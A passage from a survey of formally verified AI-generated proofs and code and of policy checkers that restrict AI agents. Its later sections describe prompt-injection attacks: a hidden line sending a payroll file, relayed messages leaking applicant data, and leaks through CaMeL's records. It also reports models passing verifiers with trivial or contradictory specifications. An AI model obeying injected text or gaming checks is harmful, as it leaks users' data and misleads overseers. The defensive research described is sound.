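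Research mathematics often uses concepts that have not yet been defined in Lean. Before formalizing 20 papers on mathematical optimization, *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) had to build a supporting library, partly by formalizing sections of a standard textbook. Theo had to define eleven new concepts for one paper about recovering a string of probabilities from damaged copies. This groundwork can be expensive; Soltani Moakhar and colleagues mention a project that spent more than $100,000 formalizing one textbook. But later papers in the same field can reuse the definitions, so they take much less work to formalize.

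With its library in place, *Paper2Lean* used between 11 million and 275 million tokens per paper, averaging 111 million. Theo used about 2 billion per paper, nearly all of it text that the models had already processed and stored. The two counts may treat such text differently, and the papers come from different fields, so the ratio is weak evidence of which system is more efficient. The 411 pages of the optimization papers became 110,910 lines of Lean, about 270 lines per page.

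The choice of model affects token use more for proofs than for statements. On three of the papers, Bai and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Terra with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek used 18% fewer tokens than Terra to write the statements but 3.4 times as many to prove them. Both models proved all 81 items, so a table of success rates would not show this difference.

### Whether Lean checked the right theorem

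Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the paper, because it has no access to the paper. All 20 of the *Paper2Lean* projects compiled without a *sorry*. Four experts then compared the projects with the original papers, with two experts per paper, and judged 473 of the 494 formalized items faithful. The other 21, about 4%, were spread over seven papers, and in one of those a quarter of the items were wrong.

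One of the 21 shows that a verified theorem can be trivial. The source paper states that a moving point converges to a limit in a strong sense if the space has a certain property. The Lean version left out the moving point. It assumed the property and concluded that the property holds, so its proof was just *id*, the function that returns its input unchanged. An automatic check of the statement's meaning had approved it before the proof stage, probably because the paper introduces the claim with "By a similar argument" and leaves the details to the reader.

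Theo has several defences against such mistakes. After it writes a new definition, it tries to prove familiar facts about it. If a definition of prime numbers mistakenly includes 1, for example, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, so Theo will fail to prove that every number has a unique prime factorization, and the failure points to the bad definition. Theo also has a model translate the Lean statement back into prose without seeing the original prose, then compares the two versions. It first removes comments from the code, because a comment describing the intended theorem could give a false impression of what the code says. Human experts still checked the final statements.

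They also had to check the axioms. Theo may accept a result from earlier literature as an axiom, just as a referee normally doesn't re-prove the results an author cites. Two of the seven formalizations needed no such axioms, and the other five needed one to three each. Theo's proof of OpenAI's result on the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, runs to 14,831 lines of Lean and relies on two axioms. To trust it, a person has to read the main theorem, the definitions it uses and those two axioms. Lean's kernel checks the rest. This is much less work than refereeing the whole proof, though it takes someone who knows both Lean and the subject.

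Formalization can also uncover mistakes in the original. One of the seven papers, by Huy Tuan Pham, had passed peer review when Theo failed to prove one of its lemmas. The system then produced a computer-verified counterexample showing that the lemma was false as stated and that a later step of the published proof did not follow. An expert confirmed the gap. The paper's main theorem may still be true, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues completed the formalization by accepting the unproved step as an axiom. A strict rule would instead hold the theorem back until somebody found a valid proof. That would keep an error out of the literature if the theorem is false, but would be a loss to anyone who could have used the theorem in the meantime if it is true.

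## Writing programs together with their correctness proofs

A mathematical proof only has to be correct, but a program also has to run within reasonable time and memory. A model that writes verified software must produce both working code and a proof that the code meets its specification, and it can succeed at one while failing at the other.

### What the verifier needs besides code

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give the example of a Dafny method that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n. With new names and an explicit line about termination, it looks like this:

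```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
    decreases n - k
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

Four kinds of line are there only for the verifier:

- **Precondition** (*requires*): what must be true of the input.
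- **Postcondition** (*ensures*): what the method guarantees about its output.
- **Loop invariant** (*invariant*): a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass.
- **Termination argument** (*decreases*): a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink forever.

Dafny can't run the loop for every n, so it checks one arbitrary pass, about which it knows only what the invariants state. The proof has three steps:

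1. Before the loop, k and total are both 0, and 0 · 1/2 = 0.
2. If total is k(k+1)/2 before a pass, then afterwards it is k(k+1)/2 + (k+1), which equals (k+1)(k+2)/2. That is the same formula for the new k.
3. The loop stops when k is at least n. The other invariant says that k is at most n, so k = n and total = n(n+1)/2.

Dafny needs the line `invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2` to complete the proof. Without it, Dafny could establish that `k = n` after the loop but nothing about `total`, and it would reject a correct program.

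Some of the missing lines state facts so obvious that a person would not think to write them. *DafnyPro* (2026) gives the example of a method that checks whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. The verified version asserts that the whole array equals the slice from its start to its end, and a failed attempt lacks this assertion.

For harder problems, the proof is usually longer than the program. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 programming-competition problems with verified solutions in Rust. The median lengths are 33 lines for the code, 26 for the specification and 94 for the proof.

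### Success rates in Dafny, Verus and Lean

*A benchmark for vericoding* gives models specifications, some based on the documentation of mathematical software, and asks for verified code in Dafny, Lean or Verus (a verifier for Rust programs). A model gets five attempts on most tasks and sees the verifier's error messages after each failure. The table shows some of the results from September 2025.

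| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.9% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| At least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The benchmark's headline success rates are those in the last row, which no single model came close to.

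Dafny is easier partly because its whole numbers have no upper limit. Verus checks the fixed-size numbers that a processor uses, so it also requires a proof that no calculation overflows. If total were a 32-bit number, the method above would overflow at n = 100,000, where the sum is 5,000,050,000. A Verus version would need a precondition that limits n and a proof that the limit is low enough. Models' training data also contains less Verus code, and the Lean in it is mostly mathematics. The models got only a few rounds of feedback per task, far fewer than people rely on when they write Lean proofs.

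The tasks also differed between the three languages. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, argue that success in one language might mean passing a trivial safety check, while success in another requires a full proof of correctness. They wrote matching specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in all three. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40% in Dafny, 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean, with 15 rounds of repair. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43%, 12% and 12%, with eight rounds. The models therefore still did best in Dafny under a fairer comparison, though Zhao and colleagues concede that the shared specification style may be unnatural in Lean.

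They also classified Gemini's errors. In Dafny, it soon fixed its syntax errors and spent the remaining rounds on logical errors. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors through the last round, and in Lean it cited lemmas that don't exist, as models also do in mathematics.

Verus is much less of an obstacle for a better model with more time. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) takes its proof tasks from nine real Rust projects. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 tasks, averaging 15 minutes and $13.70 per task. On 460 tasks without ready-made lemmas, it completed 87%, but the average cost rose to $52.

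### The same problems with and without a proof

*VeriContest* comes closest to measuring per-task loss, because it tests ordinary and verified programming on the same problems. GPT-5.5 wrote Rust code that passed all the tests for 97.5% of the problems. When it had to write the specification, the code and the proof in one attempt, it succeeded on 6.8%.

Every problem in the set has a proof that Verus accepts, but GPT-5.5 proved only 13.8% of them in one attempt, even when it was given correct code and a correct specification. On a sample of 200 problems, Xie and colleagues let it revise its proof in response to error messages, and its success rate rose to 48.5% after ten rounds. Ten independent attempts reached only 20.5%. The one-attempt figure therefore overstates how much capability is lost by requiring proofs, though the model still failed to prove about half the problems after ten rounds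 of revision.

Part of the loss comes from the formal language. Adding a correct specification to the problem description reduced GPT-5.5's success at writing plain code from 97.5% to 84.5%, although the task was the same. Models often copied number types that exist only in Verus proofs into executable code.

The comparison leaves out most of the coverage loss because Xie and colleagues excluded problems that need decimal arithmetic, priority queues or search trees, which their Verus setup could not handle. They also discarded any problem that neither a coding agent nor a human expert could verify within about 40 minutes.

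Models have improved since then. In *Djinnlang*, Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) had two coding agents, one using Claude Fable 5.1 and the other GPT-6 Astra, each write a Sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language in verified Dafny. Both agents could run the verifier without limit, and each proved all 256 required statements. Astra also implemented the project's own compiler from a 4,088-line specification. This took 4,715 lines of code, 31,823 lines of proof and several days, and would have cost about $1,950 at list prices. Four programs are too few for a reliable success rate, but a model that can keep revising evidently gets much further than one would expect from the one-attempt scores.

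### DafnyBench from 2024 to 2026

DafnyBench is older than most of these tests. It consists of 782 existing Dafny programs with their loop invariants and assertions removed, and a model has to restore enough of them for each program to verify.

| Date | System | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 68% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% |
| September 2025 | At least one of several models | 96.8% |
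| January 2026 | DafnyPro | 86.2% |
| June 2026 | AxDafny, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% |

Breen and colleagues report a result 6.5 percentage points better than DafnyPro's, which they take to be the best earlier one. Claude Opus 4.1 had already done better than DafnyPro, so the gain over the best single model was about 3.5 points.

Repair also raises success rates here. GPT-5.5 verified 54.6% of the programs in one attempt and 88.9% with AxDafny. Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 68.5% in one attempt, about the same as the best system of 2024, which could revise its answers.

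A score above 90% shows that models are good at annotating short programs already written in a verifiable form. According to *Learning from Mutants* (2026), only 472 of the 782 programs contain a loop and fail to verify without their invariants. The programs also came from the internet, so models may have seen the answers in training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* notes that the benchmark doesn't test repairing a specification or building proofs within a large code base.

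### Verified programs that are too slow

Breen and colleagues also tested AxDafny on writing programs from scratch. AxDafny proposes a program, reads the verifier's error messages and tries again, up to 20 times. It rejects any program that changes the specification or contains a command that skips the proof. The researchers translated 250 programming-competition problems from LiveCodeBench Pro into Dafny specifications. AxDafny produced verified solutions to 56.4%: 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. With one attempt per problem, GPT-5.5 produced verified solutions to 11.6% overall and 4% of the hard ones. The difference combines the benefit of the error messages with that of having up to 20 attempts instead of one.

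Next, they compiled the verified easy and medium solutions to Python and ran them on the competition's original tests, with the original time limits.

| | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 100 | 100 |
| Verified solutions | 75 | 52 |
| Passed the tests | 32 | 6 |
| Ran out of time | 39 | 44 |
| Ran out of memory | 4 | 2 |

The proofs were meant to rule out wrong answers, and none of the 127 verified programs failed by giving one. But only 38 of the programs (30%) were usable in the competition.

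One cause is that the specifications don't limit running time. A verifier could accept at least three programs that satisfy the summing method's postcondition. The first calculates n(n+1)/2 directly, which takes three operations. When n is a million, the loop takes a million passes, and a third program that repeatedly adds 1 would take about 500 billion additions.

Simple algorithms are also easier to prove correct. Suppose a program must decide whether any two numbers in a list add up to a target. The obvious method tries every pair, and its invariant is just that no pair tried so far works. A faster method sorts the list and moves inwards from both ends, discarding one number at each step. Its invariant is that no discarded number could have been part of a solution, and the proof has to show why. With 200,000 numbers, the obvious method may try about 20 billion pairs, while the faster one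 needs at most 200,000 steps after sorting. Giving a model credit only for a finished proof therefore encourages it to choose the obvious method.

The third cause, unrelated to proof, is that Dafny's compiler translates sets and other data structures into Python code that can be slower than Python's own versions. Breen and colleagues replaced some of this code with faster equivalents but didn't measure how many failures the rest caused. Compiling the same programs to a faster language would help distinguish failures caused by bad algorithms from those caused by slow translation.

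Models that write ordinary code do much better on LiveCodeBench Pro. On its public leaderboard, GPT-5.2 solved 90% of the easy problems and 52% of the medium ones, compared with 32% and 6% for AxDafny's programs. The comparison is loose because the models differ, the leaderboard's programs didn't pass through Dafny's compiler, and the leaderboard covers the site's current problems, which may differ from the 250 that Breen and colleagues selected. GPT-5.2 solved only 16% of the hard problems, while AxDafny verified solutions to 28%, but Breen and colleagues don't report running those 14 solutions. If they passed as rarely as the medium ones, only one or two would be fast enough.

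*AlgoVeri* provides more evidence that models simplify the algorithm. Gemini 3 Flash produced verified Dafny programs for 56% of *AlgoVeri*'s tasks, but the share fell to 40% after another model checked that each program used the requested algorithm. Some of the rejected programs assumed a contradiction, which lets anything be proved. Others used a simpler version of the algorithm, such as one for tracking groups of connected items without the step that makes it fast.

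A specification can determine every output without determining how fast the program runs. The language used in *Djinnlang* requires a proof that any two outputs satisfying the specification for the same input are equal. Yet on the hardest Sudoku puzzles, Fable's final solver took 0.13 seconds and Astra's took 47.8, about 370 times as long. A verified compiler such as CompCert loses far less speed because it keeps the programmer's algorithm, whereas in *Djinnlang* the model chooses the algorithm. Henniger and colleagues picked programs with both an obvious slow solution and a much faster one, so the gap is probably larger than usual. They had no unverified programs to compare with, so the experiment doesn't show how much speed was lost to the proofs themselves.

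More effort can recover some of the speed. After the first proof, each agent had one round to make its programs faster. Changes counted only if the proofs still passed and the programs ran faster. Fable's interpreter went from 77 seconds to 18.5 on one long test. That round took 12 hours and would have cost $546 at list prices, compared with $73 for the original program and proof. Astra spent $47 on all three programs, including optimization, against Fable's $1,026, so the difference in speed may partly reflect how much work each agent did.

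A developer will usually notice a slow program, but an untrusted model could write code that is slow only on certain rare inputs, which an attacker could use to overload a service. Henniger and colleagues' verifier would currently accept such code, but they plan to let programmers state limits on running time in the specification.

### Specifications that accept the wrong program

A specification can be too weak in ways that are easy to miss. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program must decide whether an array is a rotated sorted list. A draft specification required only that if the program answers yes, the array has this property, so a program that always answers no satisfies it. The specification should have required the program to answer yes if and only if the array has the property.

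Such mistakes are common even in carefully built benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Specifications with problems | How researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 16 of 189 (8.5%) | Random testing and an AI prover |
| CLEVER | 18 of 161 (11.2%) | Random testing |
| VeriContest | 60 of 1,006 (6.0%) | Running them on known wrong answers |
| AxDafny's 250 problems | 14 of 250 (5.6%) | Review by a language model |

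The methods differ, so the table can't show which benchmark is worst. Xie and colleagues found their 60 after human experts had already reviewed the specifications. One specification was for a program that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent, but it also accepted −9 and −8. In one AxDafny problem, a solution that had to choose a set of objects could have counted the same object twice. Before using the benchmarks, both teams corrected the errors they found.

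The vericoding benchmark deliberately kept some flawed specifications. When its creators inspected a sample of successful solutions, roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations of the original specifications. Weak specifications make the capability cost look smaller than it is, because a trivial program counts as a success.

The problem gets worse when a model writes the specification for its own program. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) tests this on 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python, checking both whether the verifier accepts the program and whether the specification covers the task's requirements. Some programs passed the verifier only because the specification left requirements out.

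Requiring a single permitted output, as *Djinnlang* does, would catch the faulty specification for rotated arrays, since that specification allows both yes and no when the array has the property. It wouldn't catch a specification that gives the sum from 0 to n as n(n−1)/2, which is wrong but unambiguous. It also forces the programmer to choose when several answers are equally good. A Sudoku grid may have many solutions, so Henniger and colleagues had to specify the one that comes first in numerical order. For some tasks, nobody can write an adequate specification.

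Random testing can find weak specifications with little computation. It tries different outputs for an input whose correct answer is known, and reports any wrong output that the specification accepts. Feng and colleagues found 13 of VERINA's 16 faulty specifications in nine minutes on a laptop, while comparing specifications with an AI prover took about eight hours. They also had a language model write new specifications for 188 of the VERINA problems, using random tests to catch mistakes. Only five departed from what the problem asked, fewer than in the human-written originals. All five were too strict, so a verifier could have rejected correct programs. The tests missed the three most serious errors because the example answers happened to satisfy the extra conditions.

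## Agents that may take only actions a checker approves

People usually can't write a specification of the right result for an AI agent that reads email and sends files. A checker can still judge each action against a policy, but an agent can follow the policy without doing its job. Researchers have measured how much such policies reduce agents' capabilities mostly in defences against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

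### One request, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent to send a report to the address in Bob's email. An ordinary agent reads the email and then decides what to do next, so an attacker who has slipped in a line such as "also send the payroll file to this address" may change what the agent does.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), settles the steps before any model reads the email. It uses two language models. The *privileged* model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program along these lines:

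```
email   = find_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_reader("Which address does this give?", email)
report  = open_file("report.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The *quarantined* model handles the second line. It reads the email and returns an address, but it has no tools, so it can't act on any instructions in the email. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks each tool call against a policy before making it. A policy might allow a private file to be sent only to people who have permission to read it.

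*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls one part of the resulting guarantee *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent can take only the steps in its program and that only trusted information shapes the program. The line about the payroll file therefore can't add a step, but it could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address. The policy covers that case because the attacker has no permission to read the report.

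None of this guarantees that the task succeeds. If Bob's email contains two addresses, the quarantined model may return the wrong one, and if the folder contains two reports, the program may attach the old one. The interpreter will send the file as long as the recipient has permission to read it.

The guarantee also depends on accurate records. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a gap in CaMeL's records. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and a program changes it to "no" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes", but CaMeL doesn't record that this value now reveals something about the balance, so a later line can email it to anyone. Garby and colleagues wrote a different interpreter and proved in Lean that it has no such leaks, apart from what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

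### How many tasks the restriction loses

Two other recent systems let the agent read the data and decide as it goes, and check only the calls it proposes. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires each call to have a permitted purpose, follow any required earlier steps and avoid forbidden combinations. Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, must have support from a trusted source. Each approved call gets a short-lived permit that covers only that call.

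*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) focuses on combinations of actions. An agent with permission to read confidential documents and send external email could leak the documents by doing both. Muruaga's checker keeps a history of the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. High-impact actions also need a person's approval.

Most of the measurements use AgentDojo, which has 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings (office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack) and 949 pairings of a task with an attack. The table shows by how many percentage points each restriction lowered task success. The CaMeL figures come from later studies, including *AgentSys* (2026), not from the paper that introduced CaMeL.

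| Restriction | Model | Test | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 33.6 |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o | AgentDyn | 53.3 |
| CaMeL, no data policy | Average of five models | AssetOpsBench | 21.6 |
| CaMeL, no data policy | Average of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 | AssetOpsBench | 13.4 |
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 3.1 |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 7.2 |
| Bounded Agents, a person may approve | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AgentDojo, with attacks | 8.6 |
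| Bounded Agents, approval refused | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AgentDojo, with attacks | 13.9 |

AgentCap lost three tasks with GPT-4o and seven with GPT-5.4. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

Muruaga ran each condition three times, but every case included an attack. That probably makes the loss look smaller than it would be on harmless tasks, because attacks also derail the undefended agent. AgentCap's results show this effect. With attacks present, the loss disappeared for GPT-4o, which completed 74.9% of its tasks with AgentCap and 73.6% without it, and GPT-5.4 lost less than a percentage point.

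The restrictions stopped most attacks. AgentCap cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Muruaga tested a harder case by inserting the malicious call directly, as if the attacker controlled the model. Between 75% and 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded without the checker, depending on the setting, and none succeeded with it.

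### Plans that depend on unseen data

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL's agents mostly fail because they commit to a program too early. For example, Bob might write in an email, "Use the address on my contact card." An ordinary agent would look up the card, but CaMeL's program has no step for that. In another kind of failure, a helper agent can't find data for the requested dates and returns data for nearby ones. The program then uses the wrong data because it has no step to check the dates.

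Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with its data policies switched off on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in managing industrial equipment. The loss therefore comes from having to write the program in advance, not from refused calls. It averaged 13.4 points for the two strongest models, which implies about 27 for the other three.

Early commitment doesn't easily explain the 33.6 points that GPT-4o-mini lost on AgentDojo. *AgentSys* attributes the drop to rigid execution paths. But Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, so failing all six would lower the score by about 6 points. A small model's errors in writing whole programs, or calls that the policy refused, may account for more of the loss.

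A planner can prepare for surprises by writing branches. In Bob's case, the program could use the address in the email if there is one and otherwise look up his contact card. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes one plan at the start, with loops and branches for observing the screen, testing a guess about what it shows and then acting.

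Every branch also gives an attacker another option, because the text of the email determines which branch runs. Garby and colleagues found an extreme case in AgentDojo's banking tasks. The user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Such a program can carry out almost any instructions in the file, including an attacker's. With CaMeL's policy checks off, a kind of attack that a fixed plan normally blocks succeeded in two runs.

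### Several agents working together

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. Suppose a coordinating agent asks a mail agent for the address in Bob's email, then sends a file agent the message "Send the report to" followed by whatever the mail agent returned. The file agent treats the whole message as its user's instructions. If the attacker's line about payroll came back with the address, the file agent's privileged model reads it and may add a step to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on three agents, each running CaMeL correctly, and got a list of job applicants sent to an outside address.

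The solution, multi-CaMeL, gives every message two parts. For example, the coordinating agent writes "Send the report to the recipient provided" in the first part and puts the address in the second. The receiving agent's privileged model never receives the second part. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a value from a tool.

The new rule lowered AssetOpsBench scores by 3.2 points on top of CaMeL's own loss, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.2% to zero. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9% succeeded, ranging from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5, so the restriction had no measurable benefit for GPT-5.5 on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because attackers who adapt to a model have had some success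 against every frontier model in a large public competition.

### Correct actions that the policy refuses

A data policy can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes as much as planning ahead does. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with each of two models. With the policy on, it completed 18 of 48 runs with each model, about half as many as with the policy off. On the 21 Slack tasks, a similar system, TypeGuard, completed 15 with its policies off and 8 when its developers switched them on. CaMeL completed 7.

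Many of the lost tasks have the same form as the request about Bob's email. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill whose amount and recipient are in a file. The policy treats the file as untrusted and prevents it from determining a payment. AgentCap would block sending Bob's report for the same reason if its policy protected the recipient and trusted nothing in the body of an email. A rule against reading confidential files and then sending external email would also block the email, though Muruaga's system can make an exception if the task declared at the start requires both.

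A policy based only on where data came from can't solve this problem. If an attacker replaces the address in Bob's email, the false address comes from the same place as the real one would have, so the policy must accept both or refuse both.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, can accept them. Its planner may *endorse* a value, or mark it as trusted for a particular use, but only before any untrusted data arrives. On the banking tasks, Randori completed roughly twice as many runs as CaMeL with its policy on. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocked that attack but couldn't do the task.

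TypeGuard's developers argue that many of these tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", which would make refusing them correct. These refusals still reduce coverage, because the agent couldn't fulfil a user's legitimate request.

Other refusals are easier to recover from. Under AgentCap's banking policy, an agent can't send money until it has checked the balance. The agent receives the reason for the refusal, so it can check the balance and try again. Retrying doesn't help when the policy contradicts itself. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built a tool that looks for contradictions, and it found that no agent could delete a customer record under their customer-service policy, because one rule required a permission that another prohibited.

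Language models can also write the policy, but they tend to make it too narrow. Progent, another system that checks tool calls, has a model generate rules for each task. With GPT-4o, it completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap's handwritten policies. Its rules often allowed only argument values that the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

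### Tool descriptions, approvals and computing

CaMeL's privileged model writes code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it. If a calendar tool returns a list of meetings, the code must use the right name for the time field, which could be "start" or "start_time". An ordinary agent can read the output to find out. AgentDojo's tool descriptions omit these details, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added them for every tool, as CaMeL's developers had done. Without them, success rates were too low for a reasonable comparison. The published losses therefore exclude the effect of poor descriptions, which anyone deploying CaMeL can also avoid by documenting each tool once.

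Human approval recovered 5.3 of the 13.9 points that Bounded Agents otherwise lost. It eliminated a 4-point loss on the travel tasks, but reduced the loss on the Slack tasks only from 16.5 points to 13.0, because most refusals there came from rules that an approver can't override. Muruaga simulated the approver, so these figures don't account for the time a real approver takes to answer or the risk that they approve something harmful.

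Policy checks take almost no time. Muruaga's finished within 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, and the median time for each of AgentCap's was under 0.2 milliseconds. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's "substantial runtime overhead" to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model. Each of these uses extra model tokens, and the number depends on how often the first program fails.

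### A framework with a machine-checked proof

A sound policy is no protection if the software that enforces it has a bug. Moon and Varshney address this problem with a Dafny proof for the PocketFlow framework. The proof holds for any model, so a more capable model can't get around the policy through the framework's interface.

That interface has only four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files inside one folder, call tools on an approved list and take a limited number of steps. If the list includes a tool for sending email, the agent can send Bob's report to an attacker without violating the policy. Moon and Varshney's method could accommodate a rule about recipients, because the recipient is an argument of the action. But that rule would face the same difficulty as CaMeL's policy, since the checker would have to accept or refuse an address with no way to confirm that it was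 Bob's. The proof makes enforcement more reliable but does not reduce false rejections.

Language models used a modest 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run to write the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. In one test, however, a specification was trivially true. The policy template had no field for the agent's sensitive operation, and a model with access to the code left the closest field blank. The policy covered only what was recorded in that field, so it had nothing to check. Dafny accepted the specification, which also passed three additional quality tests.

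The proof also requires every effect on the outside world to pass through the interface. A general command line would satisfy that condition but make the guarantee nearly worthless, because a single permitted action could do almost anything. A narrow interface gives a strong guarantee but lets the agent attempt fewer tasks.

### Short tool lists and open-ended work

AgentDojo probably understates how many everyday tasks an agent would no longer be able to complete. Its tasks average about 20 available tools, 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications. Li and colleagues built a more demanding benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks average 33 tools, 7.1 steps and 3.2 applications. Three commercial models completed between 52% and 60% of AgentDyn's tasks without a defence and between 7% and 25% with Progent. Progent reduces completion far less on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues found that Progent had difficulty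 assigning the right permissions among so many tools, and that its errors accumulated until it blocked nearly every useful action.

Even a checker that rarely makes mistakes can block many long tasks. Suppose it wrongly refuses 2% of the calls a task needs, each refusal is independent, and the agent can't work around a refusal. The agent would complete 93% of tasks that need 3.5 calls on average, 87% of those that need 7, and 36% of those that need 50.

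The policies in these tests also fit the tasks unusually well. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, then froze them before running the tests. A company that deploys an agent has the tool descriptions but no list of what its users will ask for, so its policy will presumably block more legitimate requests than AgentCap's did.

More tools don't necessarily require many more rules. Muruaga groups tools into six to nine broad classes of action, such as reading and writing, and found that three to nine forbidden pairs per setting were enough, along with up to eight longer sequences. The number of rules depends on how many outcomes the policy must prevent. The drawback of broad classes is that an attack can use the same class of action as the user's own task, as 14 of the 18 inserted attacks that got past the checker did. Finer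 classes could separate some of these attacks from the user's task, but somebody would have to write and maintain more rules.

In open-ended work, the text an agent reads can also contain instructions that the user would want it to follow. Bob's email might say that the report is too large to attach and give a link for uploading it, or a shop's checkout page might ask the customer to log in first. Earlier benchmarks contain few such instructions, so a defence can block every instruction in the text the agent reads with little loss in performance. Every AgentDyn task includes at least one that the agent needs to follow.

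CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any model tested, and no attack succeeded against it. DRIFT, a more flexible defence, makes an initial plan but can approve departures from it while the agent works. It completed 30% to 37% of the tasks with the three commercial models, and between 0.8% and 3.1% of attacks succeeded.

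## Search guided by an exact checker

A checker that recognizes correct answers can make a system more capable, whereas a policy checker can only take options away from an agent. The capability gain comes from search, because a model that is usually wrong can generate answers until one passes the check.

### Many attempts and one check

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If the checker is both sound and complete, then:

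> chance of success within n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k.

False rejections make the process slower but no less reliable. If the checker rejects half of all correct answers at random, the model needs 119 attempts instead of 59 for a 95% chance of success. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) treats false rejections as the lesser problem because a system can generate more answers. More attempts don't help if the checker rejects every correct answer to a particular problem, as a solver that can't handle loops might.

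False acceptances are worse. If the checker accepts a fraction q of wrong answers, then:

> chance that an accepted answer is right = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p and q both at 5%, this is about 51%. It is the same whether the checker accepts the second attempt or the fiftieth, so more computing can't improve it. On a problem that the model can't solve at all, every accepted answer is wrong, and 60 attempts produce at least one 95% of the time. More attempts therefore yield more right answers on problems the model can solve and more wrong answers on the rest. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* finds that with the imperfect checkers it studied, the best number of attempts is often below 10.

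Harder problems need stricter checkers. If 5% of proposed answers are correct, the checker can accept at most about 1 in 360 wrong answers for 95% of accepted answers to be correct. If only 1% are correct, the limit is about 1 in 1,900.

### The same attempts without an exact checker

A system without an exact checker can still choose among its answers, for example by taking the most common one. But if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, sampling more answers makes this method more likely to choose the wrong one. With an exact checker, the same model would find the right answer within ten attempts 97% of the time.

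*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured this difference on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, using the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model found the right answer at least once on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts, and on 98.4% with 10,000. Majority voting and learned scoring models stopped improving after roughly 100 attempts. The 98.4% is an upper limit because it assumes a perfect checker. With 10,000 attempts, some of the right answers may be lucky guesses that a proof checker would have rejected.

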